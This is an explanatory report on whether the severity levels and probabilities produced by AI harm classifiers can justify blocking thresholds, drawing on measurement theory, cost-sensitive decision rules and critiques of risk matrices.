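# Can ordinal severity scores from AI harm classifiers support sound blocking thresholds?

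## How harm classifiers rate content and how ratings lead to blocking

A harm classifier is a model that reads a prompt or a response and rates how harmful it is, or how likely it is to break a content policy. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to check what users type and what the chatbot's main model writes back. Developers build some classifiers, called guard models, from language models. The classifier only produces a rating, and a separate rule turns that rating into a decision, usually by comparing it with a blocking threshold, the score or level at which the filter stops the content. Whether the rule makes sense depends on what the rating measures, and ratings that look alike can measure different things.

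Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use the company's Gemini models, includes a code sample in which the filter blocks a response. The developer instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores Gemini's response for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. Harassment gets a probability score of 0.716, which the filter converts to the level "medium", while the probability scores in the other categories are close to zero. Because the developer has set the filter to block anything at "low" or above, it deletes the text and returns an empty response, with a code that gives safety as the reason. If the developer had chosen to block only at "high", the filter would have let the same response through.

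### Four kinds of output

The 0.716 in this example is a violation probability, the estimated chance that an item breaks the policy, however mild or grave the breach. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get such a number out of a guard model. The model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and before it answers it computes a raw score for each word. Call the raw scores s and u. The violation probability is then

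p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

If u exceeds s by 2, the result is about 0.88. The calculation doesn't include how bad the violation would be, so a guard model can be 99% sure that a mild insult breaks a rule against insults.

High "confidence" can mean that content is almost certainly harmless or almost certainly a violation, because sources define the term differently. In their research paper, Liu and colleagues use it for the probability that the model attaches to whichever answer it gives, so a guard model that answers "safe" with a confidence of 0.97 assigns a violation probability of 0.03. Google's product documentation uses "confidence score" for the violation probability itself, and divides it into four confidence levels from negligible to high.

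A severity level is one of a few ordered grades of harm. It does not measure how sure the classifier is. Microsoft grades text and images as safe, low, medium or high separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For violence, its example of safe text is a thank-you that ends "You are the bomb!", and its example of high severity is a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives.

A continuous risk score is a fine-grained number meant to rise with severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to score content from 0 to 100, guided by a rubric that assigns a band of 20 points to each of five tiers from benign to extreme. Operators block content scoring 20 or more for strict moderation, 40 or more for moderate and 60 or more for loose. The meaning of a score of 63 still comes from the tiers, even though it looks more like a measurement than the word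 "high" does.

Probability and severity can rank the same content differently. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters of the Gemini API, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might well consider the second more severe. These filters block on probability alone, so a threshold between the two scores would then block the first sentence and allow the second. The two ratings can also differ within a single response. In another sample from Google, a blocked response has a probability of 0.954 (high) for dangerous content but a severity of 0.434 (medium). For hate speech, the same response has negligible probability and low severity.

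Researchers sometimes present a score for how likely content is to be unsafe as a score for how severe it is. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted requests and responses about images into five "safety levels" according to the verdicts of three existing guard models. The top level, "unsafe core", requires all three to find the item unsafe, and the middle levels hold items on which they disagree. The team ordered the levels by how often items with each combination of verdicts were labelled unsafe in two datasets. The levels therefore grade how likely an item is to be unsafe, but the paper describes the 0–100 score its model derives from them as a representation of risk severity. A mildly abusive message that all three guard models find unsafe would be placed in the top level, above possible bomb-making instructions on which they disagree. When human annotators compared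 items from different levels, they contradicted the order in only about 11% of cases. But they were asked which item was "riskier", which can mean more likely to be a violation or worse if it is one.

### Which arithmetic a scale permits

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the kind of scale determines which calculations are legitimate. An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom, but not whether the winner led by a second or a minute. A set of places has a middle value, but sums and averages of places have no firm meaning. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so differences and averages make sense but ratios do not. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives the standard example: 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the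 same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as weight, has both equal steps and a true zero, so ten kilograms is twice five and all ordinary arithmetic applies.

Severity levels appear to be ordinal, but calculating expected harm, as decision theory requires, takes at least an interval scale. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

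One way to test whether a calculation suits an ordinal scale is to change the numbers that stand for the levels, keep their order, and see whether the conclusion still holds. Larroulet Philippi applies this test to the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 to 10 by which mineral scratches which. Minerals of hardness 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three minerals of hardness 3. Replacing 2, 3 and 4 with 4, 8 and 16 preserves every fact about scratching but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. One group has a higher average under every such relabelling only if its share of members above each level is at least as large as the other group's, and larger for at least one level.

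*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific questions, fails the check. It scores a response by multiplying the question's hazard level (1 to 5) by the sum of two ratings of the response (each 1 to 4), then dividing by eight. A refusal scores zero. A level-2 question whose answer gets top marks on both ratings scores 2 × 8/8 = 2, and a level-4 question whose answer gets 2 and 2 scores 4 × 4/8 = 2. This tie depends on the numbers used as labels. If the hazard levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, in the same order, the scores would be 2 and 5. The 0–100 score of Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it averages the level numbers as if they were evenly spaced. An item scores 50 if the model splits its probability equally between the bottom and top levels, and also if it puts all the probability on the middle level.

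Renumbering severity levels doesn't change which one is highest, as long as their order stays the same. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical advice from AI models on a scale of 0 to 5, where "stop your insulin" is a 5 and trying a saline rinse is a 1. Its overall rating is the worst level in any category, on the grounds that severity "is ordinal, not additive". That works as long as a 5 in one category is about as bad as a 5 in another. But a response with one severe fault gets the same rating as a response with four, which is presumably why the evaluation also counts the categories in which a response has a problem.

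Researchers have long disputed how strictly to enforce these rules. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that users of Stevens's scheme ignore the classic criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Larroulet Philippi finds the division between ordinal and interval scales too coarse. A researcher who knows that no step is three or more times as large as any other knows more than the order, and can rule out many of the relabellings that would reverse a comparison of averages.

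That seems right, so the next question is how unequal the steps between severity levels are. Guessing that they are roughly even is much harder to defend for harm than for exam grades, since a single harm scale may run from a rude remark to the planning of an attack.

### Errors, calibration and risk matrices

A false positive occurs when a filter blocks something that the policy allows, and a false negative occurs when it lets through something that the policy forbids. Blocking the insults to the universe may well be a false positive, because Google defines harassment as abusive comments that target another individual, and the universe is not an individual. The block could be correct if Gemini, which had been told to be mean, also insulted the user. Counts of these errors ignore severity, so a missed insult and a missed bomb threat each count as one false negative.

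A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the items to which it gives a violation probability of 0.7 should be violations. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into bins according to the model's confidence in its answer. They then average the gaps between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighting each gap by the bin's size. Suppose a guard model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1, or 10%.

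A classifier can rank items perfectly and still give badly calibrated probabilities. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model keeps the order the same, but items that are violations 70% of the time now score 0.35. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their measurements because they could not simply read those services' scores as probabilities.

Some papers use "calibrated" in a different sense. Ding and colleagues describe the FlexGuard score as calibrated, but they produced it by having a language model score training items against the rubric and then rescaling each score to fit the item's existing label. They rescaled scores for "safe" items to the range 0 to 40 and scores for "unsafe" items to 40 to 100, so a raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe item and 82 for an unsafe one. Their "calibrated thresholding" tries cut-offs on a small labelled sample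 and keeps the one with the best F1, a measure that balances missed violations against false alarms. Both steps may improve a filter, but neither compares a stated probability with a frequency, so a FlexGuard score of 70 does not mean that 70% of such items are violations.

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority or an action to each pair of likelihood and severity levels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces one from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, with five frequency levels and four severity levels. In that matrix, a frequent hazard of negligible severity and an improbable catastrophe are both medium risk. A filter that uses both a probability level and a severity level is in effect a risk matrix whose only entries are "block" and "allow". Risk matrices can produce range compression, where items whose harms differ greatly get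 the same level, and rank reversal, where an item with lower expected harm is rated above one with higher expected harm.

### When a blocking rule is sound

Blocking can also do harm, and how much depends on the item. Blocking a list of insults aimed at the universe does almost none. Microsoft's example of low-severity content in the self-harm category is a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A filter that blocks everything rated "low" or higher would stop that message and could do real harm.

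In this report, a blocking rule is sound, relative to a stated set of harm values, if it blocks an item exactly when the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of blocking it. Whoever runs the filter sets those values, so the developer of a violent video game and the operator of a homework helper can both have sound rules and block different things.

A weaker test applies when nobody has quantified the drawbacks of blocking but they are the same for each item being compared. A rule fails this test if it blocks an item with lower expected harm while allowing one with higher expected harm. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of being a violation that does 1 unit of harm, and another has a 20% chance of being one that does 50 units. Their expected harms are 0.9 and 10. A filter that blocks at a probability of 0.5 fails because it blocks the first message and allows the second.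 A filter that blocks only the more severe kind of violation also fails, because it would block a message with a 1% chance of doing 50 units of harm, an expected harm of 0.5, while allowing the message with an expected harm of 0.9.

A rule passes the weaker test if it only gets the order of harms right, so a rule that blocks everything passes, and so does one that blocks nothing. Ordinal levels could pass too, if the classifier were certain about every item and never rated a lesser harm above a greater one. A fully sound rule must also put the cut-off in the right place. Finding that place requires weighing the harm of an item against the harm of blocking it in the same units, which the labels low, medium and high do not provide.

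## What a blocking threshold needs to know

Whoever runs a filter chooses between two actions, and the cost of each depends on what the content really is. Let aₖ be the harm of allowing an item whose true severity level is k, and bₖ the harm of blocking it. The difference, dₖ = aₖ − bₖ, is the net loss from allowing the item instead of blocking it. It is positive for a workable plan to attack a hospital and negative for an ordinary question, which is worth answering. The operator doesn't know the true level and has only some evidence x, such as the text or the classifier's rating of it. A sound rule weights each level's net loss by its probability given that evidence, and blocks when

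Σₖ P(k | x) · dₖ > 0

This is a case of a general rule for classifiers from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Sometimes that means acting as if the less likely possibility were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Harm can be measured in any unit, because multiplying every dₖ by the same positive number leaves each decision unchanged. Zero, however, must mean that the content is equally bad to allow and to block. With four levels, an operator therefore needs three ratios that can't be derived from the order of the levels, such as how many times worse it is to let a high-severity item through than to block a safe one.

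Both harms also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a public dataset of German loan applicants. In its cost table, a bank loses 1 by refusing a good customer, 5 by lending to a bad one, and nothing in the other two cases. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost, and the profit of 1 should be recorded under the good loan. The table still gives the right net loss from lending rather than refusing, which is 5 for a bad customer and −1 for a good one. Counting the profit twice, as a cost of refusing and a gain from lending, would change the −1 to −2, and the bank would lend too freely. Similarly, a filter operator who counts the value of a helpful answer as both a benefit of allowing it and a harm of blocking it would let too much through.

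### The two-outcome threshold

Suppose an item either breaks the policy or doesn't, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, or miss, and C_FP the cost of a false positive, or false block. If the violation probability is p, the expected net loss from allowing the item is p · C_FN − (1 − p) · C_FP. That is above zero when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan derives a slightly more general form of this threshold, in which correct decisions can also have costs. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which standard learning algorithms implicitly use when they maximise accuracy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the threshold falls to 10%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the rule to a filter that screens documents for passages planted by attackers before a chatbot reads them. It treats how much worse a miss is than a false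 block as a governance decision for each deployment, and tries ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which give thresholds of 50%, 17%, 9% and 5%.

By the same formula, anyone who blocks at a probability of t is treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false block. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard model that gives each application the violation probability and lets it set its own threshold, with suggested values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the probabilities are accurate, an operator who picks 0.7 is treating a missed violation as less than half as bad as a wrongly blocked message, and one who picks 0.3 is treating it as 2.3 times as bad. Even 2.3 looks low for a category of violent content that includes real plans for an attack.

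Developers often pick a threshold without stating any costs, but their method implies some. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) chooses thresholds for guard classifiers with the Youden index, which maximises the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items let through. This minimises expected cost only if C_FN/C_FP equals the ratio of harmless to harmful items. That means a miss counts the same as a false block on a test set that is half harmful, but 99 times as much in traffic where one message in a hundred is harmful. The paper's alternative is a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that the filter misses none of them, which is right only if one miss is worse than any number of false blocks.

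F1 has a similar problem. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests a filter that scores prompts before a language model answers them, warns that the threshold with the best F1 may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusing legitimate requests. The effect of a threshold also depends on the test prompts. As the threshold rose, the system still answered few of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, but it answered many more of the unsafe ones in another benchmark, XSTest.

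The violation probability must also reflect how common violations are in actual use. Suppose half the items in a classifier's training data were violations, and the classifier gives a message a violation probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in a hundred is a violation in actual use, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the message's odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, assuming that violations look the same in training and in use, and that acceptable messages do too.

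Elkan lets costs vary from item to item, whereas so far every violation has had the same cost. In the card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if fraud is more than about 15% likely, and a $1,000 payment if it is more than about 4% likely. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* assumes that costs depend on the deployment and never on the document. That may be reasonable for planted passages, but it would be odd for a classifier that grades severity, since violations are graded because some are worse than others. Unlike a bank, which knows the size of each payment, a harm filter has to estimate how much is at stake.

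### Two items and four levels

Suppose an operator assigns these illustrative net losses to allowing an item rather than blocking it: −10 for safe, −5 for low, +20 for medium and +1000 for high. Blocking a safe item then loses 10 units of value, and allowing a high-severity item does 1000 units more harm than blocking it.

If an item is either safe or medium, the operator should block it when the probability of medium exceeds 10/30, or about 33%. If it is either safe or high, the threshold is 10/1010, or about 1%, so no single threshold on the violation probability works for both cases.

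Suppose Item A is a cryptic message that is almost certainly a crude joke but could be an instruction to an attacker, and Item B is a clear case of medium-severity abuse.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 97% low, 3% high | 100% medium |
| Expected net loss if allowed | 0.97 × (−5) + 0.03 × 1000 = 25.15 | 20 |
| Action under the expected-loss rule | block | block |
| Likeliest level | low | medium |
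| Action of a filter that blocks from medium up | allow | block |

Both items should be stopped, and A is worse. A filter that reports the likeliest level and blocks from medium up stops B and lets A through. A threshold on violation probability would also treat A more leniently. If medium and high content break the policy, A has a violation probability of 3% and B of 100%. Wall (2011) notes in passing in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that the total probability of a loss is an adequate measure of risk for someone who considers all losses equally bad, but the weights above treat some losses as worse than others.

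The result depends heavily on the weight for high severity. If that weight were 100 instead of 1000, the order of the levels and the sign of every weight would stay the same, but A's expected net loss would be −1.85 and allowing it would be correct. Allowing A becomes a mistake once the weight exceeds about 162, and A becomes worse than B at about 828. Someone who knows only that high is worse than medium can't tell whether allowing A was a mistake.

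### The case for an ordinal cut-off

Still, there is a good case for blocking at a severity level. The rule "block medium and above" uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order never changes its decisions, though it can change those of a rule that averages level numbers. An operator can also explain a cut-off to users, and apply it without first settling how much worse a bomb threat is than an insult.

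A cut-off can be the best rule for an operator who sees only the reported level. The operator can't distinguish between items with the same rating, so the best policy is to block all the items at a level if their average net loss is positive. If that average rises with the reported level and crosses zero once, the levels to block are all at the top of the scale, so a cut-off is optimal.

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, give conditions under which a cut-off works for decisions based on a single number. The main condition is that, for any two possible states of the world, a higher number always shifts the evidence towards the same one of the two. If the losses are also suitable, then for any other rule there is a cut-off rule that does at least as well whatever the true state is. Athey and Levin (2001), in *The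 Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, cover a wider range of cases. Where net loss never falls as true severity rises, a cut-off is optimal if a higher reported level never lowers the probability that the true level is at least low, at least medium, or high. Larroulet Philippi's comparison of mineral averages needs the same kind of condition to stay valid when the levels are renumbered. A reasonably good classifier might well meet such a condition.

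Elkan also gives some support to ordinal scores. Naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank items correctly but produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these classifiers, Elkan recommends keeping the scores and finding the cut-off by experiment. If the ranking by probability is correct and the costs are the same for every item, an operator with enough labelled examples can match the ideal rule even when none of the probabilities are accurate.

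These results show that a best cut-off exists, but not where it is. Single crossing is the condition that net loss changes sign only once. As *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) notes, it restricts the sign of the difference between two actions, not its size. Finding the cut-off requires knowing how large the losses are and how often they occur. With the weights above, suppose that 3% of the items a filter rates "low" are really high and the rest really are low. Their average net loss is 25.15, so the operator should block everything rated low or above. If only 0.2% are really high, with the labels and their order unchanged, the average is −2.99 and the cut-off belongs at medium.

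### Where a cut-off goes wrong

The average net loss for a level can hide large differences between items. If the "high" level covers both a credible threat to one person and a plan for mass murder, its average depends on how common each is. That mix can change as the filter's users change, so a cut-off that was right last year may be wrong now even if the filter is the same.

Net loss can also fail to rise with severity. Blocking a request for advice, Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content, may do more harm than blocking a safe message. That alone doesn't make a cut-off unsound, since both messages should get through. But suppose that a filter rates encouragement of self-harm as medium and a message from someone in immediate danger as high, and that the service can help that person only if it receives the message. Net loss is then positive at medium severity but negative at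 high severity, so no cut-off gives the right decision at every level.

Another difficulty is that the classifier's developer usually draws the boundaries. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and operators can treat everything controversial as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Wang and Li report its F1 scores on datasets whose annotators used different criteria. The largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on prompts from ToxicChat, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from Aegis. Each mode therefore fits only one of the two datasets' policies. Neither mode fits an operator whose policy blocks only some controversial content, and Wang and Li criticise the model for this.

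Even with ideal boundaries, blocking does more harm in some applications than in others. Suppose item A arrives at a crisis-support service where wrongly blocking a low-severity message causes a loss of 40 units instead of 5. The expected net loss from allowing item A is now 0.97 × (−40) + 0.03 × 1000 = −8.8, so this service should allow it, while the first operator should block it, even though both see the same message and probabilities. Each could choose its own cut-off, but moving from "medium" to "low" changes the treatment of every item rated low, including those on which the two operators agree.

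Wall argues that the scores in any risk matrix don't represent a decision maker's risk unless that person set them. In Wall's example, a simulation gives the probability of each possible cost of earthquakes over 20 years. If the decision maker regards any cost above 20 units as a loss, doing nothing has an expected payoff of −8.4, so action is warranted. If the same person set the cutoff above about 27.8, the expected payoff of doing nothing would be positive, and action would not be warranted even though the forecast is the same.

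Wall also objects to multiplying probability by a severity score because people are not neutral towards risk. This is a fair criticism of scores from 1 to 4, but the expected-loss rule can account for risk attitudes. An operator who dreads catastrophes can give high severity a larger weight, as long as the weight reflects how bad the operator considers the outcome and not just the number of injuries or dollars lost.

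### The value of discarded information

A filter that reports only "low" for item A omits its 3% chance of high severity. Decision analysts measure such a loss by the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes this value, for a risk-neutral decision maker, as the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing. For a filter, the benefit is the reduction in expected net loss. The paper shows that for decision makers who are not risk-neutral, two standard measures of this value can rank the same two pieces of information differently.

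Suppose a filter with the original weights rates 100 items as low. Five are like item A, and the other 95 are certainly low. An operator who sees only the level should allow all of them, because the average net loss from allowing an item is −3.5. An operator who also sees the probabilities can block the five and allow the rest, which saves 5 × 25.15, or about 126 units. If 20 of the 100 items are like A, the average becomes slightly positive, and the operator who sees only the level should block everything. With the probabilities, the operator could allow the 80 harmless items, for a gain of 400 units. An operator without the probabilities therefore lets harm through in the first case and blocks useful content in the second.

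A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Athey and Levin restate, identifies when one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem. Roughly, this holds if someone could produce the second signal from the first without knowing anything more about the truth. A filter can compute the most likely severity level from the probabilities of each level, so an operator who uses accurate probabilities correctly will do at least as well as with that level alone. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if the probabilities are inaccurate. Even with accurate probabilities, some operators will gain nothing, for example if every item rated low is equally certain to be low.

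Weather forecasters have measured this kind of loss in practice. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather. The user should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is Elkan's threshold, because a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L − C more than protection would have. Richardson used five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. With a yes/no forecast, users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Using probabilities from an ensemble, a set of parallel runs of the forecast model, was better for every user and useful to a much wider range of users.

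Part of that gain comes from information in the extra runs that the single forecast lacked. A fairer test is to turn the ensemble's own probabilities into yes/no forecasts at a cut-off of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each cut-off suited some users but deprived others of much of the benefit, and Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable one without knowing the user's C/L. The few published estimates of C/L are all too low for a default cut-off of 0.5 to be suitable: 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loading and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

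Language models also provide evidence, although it concerns text quality rather than harm. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o, judge which of two responses was better. In one set-up, the model scores each response from 1 to 9 by computing a probability for every score, and usually only the most likely score is kept. Across all set-ups, taking the mean instead gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored responses separately and without reasoning first, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the safety portion of the benchmark, the gains were only 1.2 and 2.6 points.

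Using only the likeliest score discards useful information. The likeliest scores of the two responses were equal in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. Within those ties, comparing the means identified the better response about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The team also tested cautious rules, including one that gives a response a low score if the model assigns even a 1% probability to a low score. This rule often beat the median. An equivalent rule for harm would rate item A as high and block it regardless of the weights. The mean is also flawed as a basis for blocking, because it treats the scores as evenly spaced. The expected-loss rule avoids this by replacing the scores with net losses before averaging.

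Reasoning before scoring can remove some of this information. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their probabilities usually became more concentrated on a single score. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. A harm classifier that reasons before it rates might likewise settle on "low" for item A and leave almost no probability on "high". Publishing its probabilities would then help little.

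## What mathematics shows about severity levels and risk matrices

Engineers, hospitals and armies used risk matrices long before chatbots existed. A risk matrix sorts hazards into a few levels of frequency and severity and assigns a priority to each combination. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compared these priorities with a numerical measure of risk, the frequency of a hazard multiplied by its severity. For a harm filter, the equivalent measure is the expected harm of allowing an item.

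### Poor resolution, range compression and ambiguous inputs

The critique grew out of earlier work on systems that rate the risks of antimicrobial drugs for animals as high, medium or low. *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems* (Cox, Babayev and Huber, 2005) found that such systems sometimes rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and often give the same rating to risks that differ by many orders of magnitude.

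Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, reworks their example of a reversed ranking. Three properties of a biological weapon are each given a value from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. Agent A has the values 3, 3 and 6, and agent B has 4, 4 and 4. A looks worse when only the levels are shown, because it has two mediums and a high while B has three mediums. But both agents' values add up to 12, and if the risk is the product of the three values, B is worse by 64 to 54. (Rozell gives A's product as 36, but this error doesn't change the order.) The problem would disappear if each level stood for exactly one value. It is worst when the top level has no upper limit, as with the "high" level of a harm filter.

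Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A two-by-two matrix shows why the share is so small. Suppose frequency and severity are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Every high hazard then has a risk of at least 0.25 and every low one at most 0.25, so the matrix always orders a high and a low hazard correctly. Medium hazards can have any risk from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with the ranges for both high and low hazards. Only one random pair in eight consists of a high and a low hazard. In the other pairs, the two ratings are either equal or may be in the wrong order, although a medium hazard is still riskier than a low one on average.

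Cox and colleagues point out that range compression can reduce a rating's value for decisions to zero. If most risks are small and a few are large, the rating may not separate the large ones from the rest. For example, if a thousand messages are rated "high" and one of them does nearly all the harm, the rating doesn't help an operator who can review only ten of them choose which ten.

Cox's remaining objection is that severity has no objective level when the consequences are uncertain. Item A in the earlier example, the cryptic message that was probably a joke, rates low if judged by its most likely outcome and high if judged by its worst, so two raters who agree on every probability could still give it opposite ratings. Words for frequency can also be ambiguous. Krisper criticises the car-safety standard ISO 26262 for not drawing a clear boundary between situations that occur "a few times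 a year" and those that occur "once a month or more often". Developers have a motive to choose the rarer category, because dropping from the strictest safety class to the next can halve the development effort.

### Ratings that are worse than chance

The two-by-two matrix does much worse when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) presents Cox's example of this, in which each hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75, a hazard with severity 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is above the cut. A hazard with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a higher risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both values are below the cut.

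The matrix gives the higher rating to the smaller risk in every pair of hazards on this line whose ratings differ. It does worse than a coin toss, which would pick the greater risk half the time. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so the riskiest hazards have a frequency and a severity near 0.375. Both values are below the cuts, so the matrix rates these hazards low. Hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low and have risks above 0.125, while all the others are rated medium and have risks of 0.125 or less. The ratings do contain information, since anyone who knew the pattern could reverse them, but a rule that blocks from medium up would block the smaller risks and allow the larger ones.

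Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because decades of safety work have made the worst hazards rare. It could also arise in harm filters. People who want help with an attack have a reason to disguise the request, which would lower the classifier's violation probability, while crude insults are easy to recognise. How often harm filters show this correlation would have to be measured.

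Reversals can also occur without such a tidy pattern. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the military standard MIL-STD-882C. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency level. Each small leak has negligible severity, so it counts as a medium risk, while the large leak counts as a high risk. Yet the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

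### Which matrices are consistent

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need in order to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains the three requirements for a matrix with red cells for the highest priority and green cells for the lowest:

- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
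- Betweenness: any line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with frequency and severity both increasing, passes through a cell of some other colour on the way. A small change can't then turn the lowest rating into the highest.
- Consistent colouring: a cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and never fall as low as those in green cells. The mirror image of this rule defines green. Cells that lie between red and green, or whose risks overlap with both, get an intermediate colour.

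Two lemmas follow from the shape of equal-risk curves. All hazards with a risk of n satisfy

frequency = n / severity

This curve slopes downwards, whereas the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve can't follow an edge.

Weak consistency implies that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose they did share an edge, and draw the equal-risk curve through its midpoint. The curve passes through both cells, so the green cell contains hazards just above the curve and the red cell contains hazards just below it. Some green hazards are then riskier than some red ones, which violates weak consistency. For instance, if the shared edge is at severity 0.5, the green cell could contain a hazard with severity 0.49 and frequency 0.9, a risk of 0.44, and the red cell could contain a hazard with severity 0.51 and frequency 0.6, a risk of 0.31.

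The other lemma is that if the bottom left cell is green, no cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. The equal-risk curve for a very small n runs close to both axes and passes through every one of these cells, including the green corner. Each cell therefore contains hazards below the curve, while the green corner also contains hazards above it, so none can be red. For example, the lowest frequency level includes events that almost never happen, and even a catastrophe carries little risk if its frequency is close enough to zero.

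With all three requirements, Cox proved that the bottom row and left column must be green and that the second row and second column can't contain red. For three colours and evenly spaced levels, this leaves one possible four-by-four matrix:

| | Severity 1 (lowest) | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 4 (highest) | green | yellow | red | red |
| Frequency 3 | green | yellow | red | red |
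| Frequency 2 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Frequency 1 (lowest) | green | green | green | green |

The only permitted three-by-three matrix has a green left column and bottom row, a red top-right cell and three yellow cells. In both matrices, the colour depends only on the lower of the two levels.

Even these matrices guarantee only that a red hazard has a higher risk than a green one. In the three-by-three version, a hazard with severity 1 and frequency 0.3 has a risk of 0.30 and is green, while one with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.4 has a risk of only 0.16 but is yellow. If severity and frequency are independent and evenly spread, colour alone guarantees the right order for about 12% of random pairs of hazards with three levels on each axis, and about 22% with four.

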